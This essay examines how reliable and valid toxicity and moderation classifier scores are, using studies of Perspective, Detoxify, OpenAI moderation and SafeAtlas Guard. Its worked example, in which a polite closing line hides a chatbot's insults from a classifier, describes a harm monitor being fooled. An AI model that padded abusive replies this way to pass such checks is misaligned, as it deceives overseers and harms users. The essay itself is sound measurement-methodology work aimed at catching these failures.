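A measure is reliable if it gives the same harm the same score. If an insult scores 0.80 alone and 0.55 beside a remark about trains, the difference suggests poor reliability. A measure has construct validity if it tracks the harm it is claimed to measure. A classifier that gave every text with a swear word 0.9 and every calmly worded threat 0.2 could be perfectly reliable and a fair measure of coarse language, but useless as a measure of danger. Validity therefore depends on the purpose, and researchers have to say whether they interpret the score as a probability, a share of readers, a confidence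 or a severity before anyone can judge its validity.

### What four common uses require

| Use of the score | What the score has to do | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Sending texts to human review | Keep nearly all harmful texts above the cutoff | Exact values and some false alarms |
| Flagging at a threshold | Stay on the same side of the threshold when the harm is unchanged | Changes far from the threshold |
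| Comparing averages between groups or models | Have the same average error in each group | Errors on single texts |
| Ranking texts by severity | Give the worse text the higher score | Calibration |

Scoring errors do the least damage when the scores flag texts for human review, because reviewers correct the false alarms. But reviewers never see harmful texts that score below the threshold. Additive monotonicity would help because adding text to a comment could not push it out of the queue. Flagging requires invariance near the threshold. It also requires calibrated scores if the operator calculates the threshold from the relative harm of false alarms and missed texts.

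A classifier can be wrong about most individual texts and still correctly measure the difference between two groups' averages, as long as its average error is the same in both groups. Ranking texts by severity requires more harmful texts to get higher scores, which neither invariance to harmless edits nor calibration ensures.

### A courteous closing line

Suppose two chat systems each insult the user in 10% of their replies. System B ends every reply with "I hope this helps. Have a lovely day!" and System A doesn't. An insult scores 0.85 alone and 0.45 with the closing line, although readers find both versions equally insulting. Harmless replies score 0.05 either way.

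| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that insult the user | 10% | 10% |
| Flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | 10% | 0% |
| Flagged at a threshold of 0.4 | 10% | 10% |
| Average score | 0.13 | 0.09 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a researcher would conclude that System B never insults anyone. A threshold of 0.4 gives the right answer, but the researcher would have no reason to choose it without already knowing that the two systems are equally insulting. The averages are also misleading, since they make System B look about 30% less abusive. Collecting a million replies would make these figures more precise but wouldn't correct them.

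A developer who keeps whichever version of a chatbot scores lowest could end up with System B by accident. The risk is greater when the developer uses the same classifier for both training and testing. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used Perspective to label training texts as toxic or non-toxic, trained language models on them, and then scored the models' output with Perspective. Their best method cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts by about 61%. The models probably became less abusive, but Perspective could have labeled any abuse it underrates as non-toxic in the training data and then missed the same kind of abuse in the models' output.

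### When errors average out

Errors in scores are noise if they are as likely to raise a score as to lower it and don't depend on which group a text belongs to. If such errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 10,000 scores has a random error of 0.15 / √10,000 = 0.0015. Errors from individual harmless words could average out like this if both groups used the same mix of words. The courteous line causes bias because every reply from System B contains it.

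Counting flags is less forgiving than averaging scores. If a share *p* of texts is harmful, and the classifier flags a share *d* of the harmful texts and a share *f* of the harmless ones, then

share flagged = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Suppose 10% of comments in one forum are abusive and 20% in another, and the classifier flags 95% of abusive comments and 5% of harmless ones in both. It flags 14% of comments in the first forum and 23% in the second. Both figures are too high, but their order is right, and the gap of 9 percentage points is close to the true gap of 10. Now suppose that people in the second forum surround their abuse with more pleasantries, so the classifier catches only half of it. It then flags 14% of comments there too, and the two forums appear equally abusive.

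Human labels for a random sample from each forum would reveal this. The researcher could estimate *d* and *f* separately for each forum and solve for *p*, which is (share flagged − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). For the second forum, that gives (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.20, the true figure. For System B at a threshold of 0.5, *d* and *f* are both zero, so the formula divides by zero and the flags contain no information about how often that system insults people.

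Some summary statistics turn noise in the scores into bias. One measure that Prabhumoye and colleagues report takes the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt and averages these maximums. Averaging doesn't cancel out the errors, because the highest score tends to be one that noise has raised. If all 25 continuations should have scored 0.30 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score would typically be about 0.40.

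### A comparison that came out backwards

*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Perspective could be used to compare three American news programmes: PBS NewsHour, MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* and Fox News's *Hannity*. The study used 51 transcripts from February 2019 and 219 excerpts of about 200 words. Two people rated each excerpt on four ten-point scales, such as polite to rude.

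The raters found *Hannity* the least civil, followed by Maddow's programme and then PBS. Perspective also rated *Hannity* the least civil, but it scored PBS as significantly more uncivil than Maddow's programme. The correlation between its scores and the human ratings was 0.51 for excerpts and 0.29 for whole transcripts. Even for excerpts, a straight line fitted to the scores would account for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

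The errors differed between programmes, so averaging didn't remove them. Much of the incivility on *Hannity* was name-calling, as in online comments, and Perspective detected it fairly well. The incivility on Maddow's programme was often sarcastic. The raters gave one sarcastic excerpt 7.5 out of 10 for incivility, while Perspective gave it 0.12. On PBS, Perspective scored more than one speaking turn per programme at 0.5 or higher, although a human reader had marked only 0.29 per programme as uncivil.

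Jigsaw built Perspective for online comments, so its failure to measure incivility in news doesn't necessarily mean that it fails to measure toxicity. The researchers also chose many of the excerpts for their incivility, so the averages don't describe the programmes as a whole. But the raters and Perspective scored the same excerpts, so the selection can't explain why they ranked the programmes differently.

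### Whole documents and their parts

Researchers also have to decide how much text to score at once. Prabhumoye and colleagues scored ten documents with Perspective, first whole and then in pieces, and took a weighted average of the pieces' scores. These are the five documents that were longer than 5,000 characters:

| Length in characters | Whole document | 5,000-character pieces | 2,000-character pieces |
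|---|---|---|---|
| 6,964 | 0.221 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| 7,053 | 0.078 | 0.083 | 0.100 |
| 9,644 | 0.259 | 0.284 | 0.388 |
| 9,820 | 0.140 | 0.205 | 0.180 |
| 9,917 | 0.085 | 0.243 | 0.205 |

All five documents scored higher when split into pieces, and the ranking changed. Of the ten documents, the last one in the table had the fifth-lowest score when whole and the third-highest when split into 5,000-character pieces.

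Dilution could explain this, but so could Perspective's 501-character limit. If the limit applied at the time, the whole-document score for the longest text reflected only its first 5%, and splitting the text let the classifier score the beginning of each piece. Ten documents aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The same limit would have left more than half of each 200-word news excerpt unscored.

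The choice of unit also affects how common toxicity appears to be. In the training data that Prabhumoye and colleagues prepared, 4.14% of 2,000-token samples scored above 0.5, compared with 2.5% of documents. Part of that gap may be due to long documents, which contribute several samples but count only once as documents.

Chatbots' replies vary in length too. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) used 20 prompts to get insults from GPT-4. Perspective's average score was 0.478 for replies averaging 20 words, 0.463 for those averaging 74 and 0.382 for those averaging 528. To check whether length alone lowers the score, they repeated each short reply 25 times, and the scores rose slightly.

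This suggests that length alone didn't cause the drop. But repeating the text keeps the insult's share of it the same, as in LongGuard's repetition test, so the result can't show how adding harmless prose would change the score. With a 501-character limit, Perspective would also have read only about the first four copies. Adding 500 harmless words to each short reply would have tested dilution directly, if the classifier had read all of them.

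### Agreement between classifiers

Another way to check a result is to repeat the analysis with a different classifier. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) studied how removing toxic posts would change the content of 5 million political tweets. Removing tweets that Perspective scored above 0.8, about 3% of the total, changed the overall content roughly as much as deleting 4 of 67 topics at random. They reached the same conclusion with Detoxify, an openly available classifier, and with the highest of OpenAI's category scores for each tweet. Across tweets, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with OpenAI's.

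The agreement makes it unlikely that the result came from a quirk of Perspective. It doesn't show that the scores are right, because classifiers can make the same error, especially if they were trained on similar labels. Detoxify's training data came from comments that Jigsaw had released for public competitions. In the example with two chat systems, a second classifier might score the insult at 0.80 alone and 0.40 with the courteous line. The two classifiers would agree almost perfectly, and both would give insult rates of 10% and 0%.

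Correlation also doesn't measure the level of the scores. The average tweet scored 0.19 with Perspective, 0.11 with Detoxify and 0.12 with OpenAI, so the same threshold can flag very different numbers of tweets. Only about 10% of the tweets scored above 0.5 on Perspective. A high correlation over all 5 million tweets is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers agree on the few tweets near a threshold.

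Habibi and colleagues also took the tweets that scored above 0.5 and had GPT-4o mini rewrite them in less toxic language. The average score fell from 0.71 to 0.26. Some of that fall is surely justified, since swearing at someone is ruder than disagreeing with them. But one published example proposes putting gay, Black and Mexican people, among others, together on an island, and the rewrite keeps the proposal but names the groups more politely. The paper doesn't give the rewrite's score. If that score fell as much as the average, the classifier would be responding more to the tweet's tone than to the hostility of its idea.

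Classifiers sometimes plainly disagree. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* describes a 2025 study in which Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes gave the same 1.3 million artificial sentences to seven systems: Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). Most sentences combined "all" or "some" with the name of one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, and some also called for exclusion or harm.

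Mistral's moderation service was the most likely of the systems to classify a sentence as hate speech. The systems agreed more about sentences on race, gender and sexual orientation than about those on education, class or personal interests. They differed widely on sentences about Christians. When a sentence used a slur but praised the group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service still treated it as harmful, while the others seemed to give more weight to the praise.

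Different definitions may explain some of this disagreement. OpenAI counts hostility towards unprotected groups, such as chess players, as harassment instead of hate, and its list of protected characteristics leaves out education and class. The list includes religion, however, so it doesn't explain the disagreement about Christians. A study that compares hatred of Christians with hatred of another group could therefore reach a different answer with a different classifier, even if both classifiers worked well on race and gender.

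### Updates, refusals and zeros

A classifier update can look like a change in users' behaviour. Suppose a forum's average score rises from 0.10 in January to 0.14 in December, and the provider updated its classifier in June. If the researcher kept the January comments, they can rescore them with the new version. If those comments now average 0.13, the difference between the January and December comments accounts for only 0.01 of the rise.

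OpenAI's warning about recalibration after updates also applies to thresholds used in studies, and Prabhumoye and colleagues give a similar caution about Perspective. Researchers won't be able to rescore old texts with Perspective after it closes at the end of 2026, so anyone continuing a series of measurements will need a period in which both Perspective and its replacement have scored the same texts.

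OpenAI's guide describes other features that could distort a comparison. A chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful request, so a cautious model could look worse than one that changes the subject. An image sent without text gets a score of 0 in the categories that cover only text, including harassment. That zero means the classifier didn't assess the category, and averaging it with real scores would make a site with many images look more civil than it is. The service can also return an error instead of a score, and leaving those cases out could bias the result if errors are more common in one group.

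### What the scores do well

Large studies often have no realistic way to measure harm without a classifier. At ten seconds per tweet, one person would need almost 14,000 hours to label the 5 million tweets that Habibi and colleagues used.

Scores also separate many clear cases well. Only one of the news excerpts that people rated civil or borderline scored above 0.5 on Perspective. Scores didn't distinguish between excerpts that people rated below six, but above six they tended to rise with incivility, mainly on *Hannity*. A high score was therefore good evidence of incivility, although a low score was poor evidence of civility.

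Averages are most trustworthy when the texts are alike in form. Prabhumoye and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.97 between Perspective's scores and human evaluation in earlier work on language models' output, and their own tests used continuations of at most 20 tokens. The correlation of 0.51 for news excerpts comes from a different kind of study, but we would expect it to be lower if scores work best on short, similar texts. Comparing the same forum in two different months also helps keep the texts similar. If the classifier overrates the forum's comments by an average of 0.04 in both months, subtracting one average from the other removes the error.

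### Scores trained on ordered levels

Developers can also train a classifier on several ordered levels instead of two labels. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with 1.5 million examples based on images, users' requests about them and chatbots' responses. Their SafeAtlas Guard models assign one of five levels and a risk score from 0 to 100.

To calculate the score, the model estimates the probability that an item lies above each of the first four levels, adds the four probabilities and multiplies the sum by 25. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, they add up to 2.5 and the score is 62.5.

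For requests and responses, the levels in the training data come from the verdicts of three guard models. Items that all three label safe go in the lowest level, and items that all three label unsafe go in the highest. Items with mixed verdicts go in one of the three levels in between, based on how often items with the same combination of verdicts were unsafe in two existing datasets.

These levels are therefore closer to the probability of a violation than to its severity. A model that learned them perfectly would rank a mild violation that every guard recognises above a possible death threat that the guards disagree about.

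Human judgements broadly support the ordering. Annotators compared 1,000 pairs of items from different levels. They judged the higher-level item riskier in 71% of pairs and the lower-level item riskier in 11%, and called 18% ties. In a separate test of the scores, they agreed with the model's order in 96.6% of pairs whose scores differed by at least 50 points, but in only 52.5% of pairs whose scores differed by 5 to 15. These comparisons don't establish that the score measures severity, because people may call an item riskier when it is more likely to be harmful or when the harm would be worse.

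The main experiments test detection, ordering and agreement with people, but not whether scores stay the same after harmless additions. The scoring formula ensures that, for any one item, the probability of exceeding a higher level is never greater than the probability of exceeding a lower one, but it doesn't limit how much the score changes when the text changes. The training labels could also make the scores sensitive to such additions, because one of the three judges was Llama Guard 4, the least steady guard when researchers added encyclopedia passages to harmful queries.

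A simple test would be to add harmless sentences to requests from each level, have people confirm that the risk is unchanged, and look for score shifts. Only shifts of more than 15 points should count, because smaller differences correspond only loosely to human judgements.

### What a study should report

A study that uses moderation scores to measure harm should report:

- which harm it measures, how it reads the score, and whether it judges the whole text or the worst part
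- the classifier, its version if known, the dates of scoring, and the new scores of a saved set of texts if the work spans an update
- the length of the texts in each group, how it divided long ones, and whether the classifier read all of each text
- average scores and the share flagged at several thresholds, with the number of errors, refusals and unsupported categories in each group
- human labels for a random sample from every group, including texts with low scores, and the classifier's rates of missed harm and false alarms in each
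- the results of swapping harmless features between groups, such as removing System B's closing line and adding it to System A's replies, alongside the broader tests of benign additions
- results from a second classifier, preferably one with different training data, including how often the two disagree near the threshold
- for any claim about severity, how often people who compare pairs of texts agree with the order of the scores.
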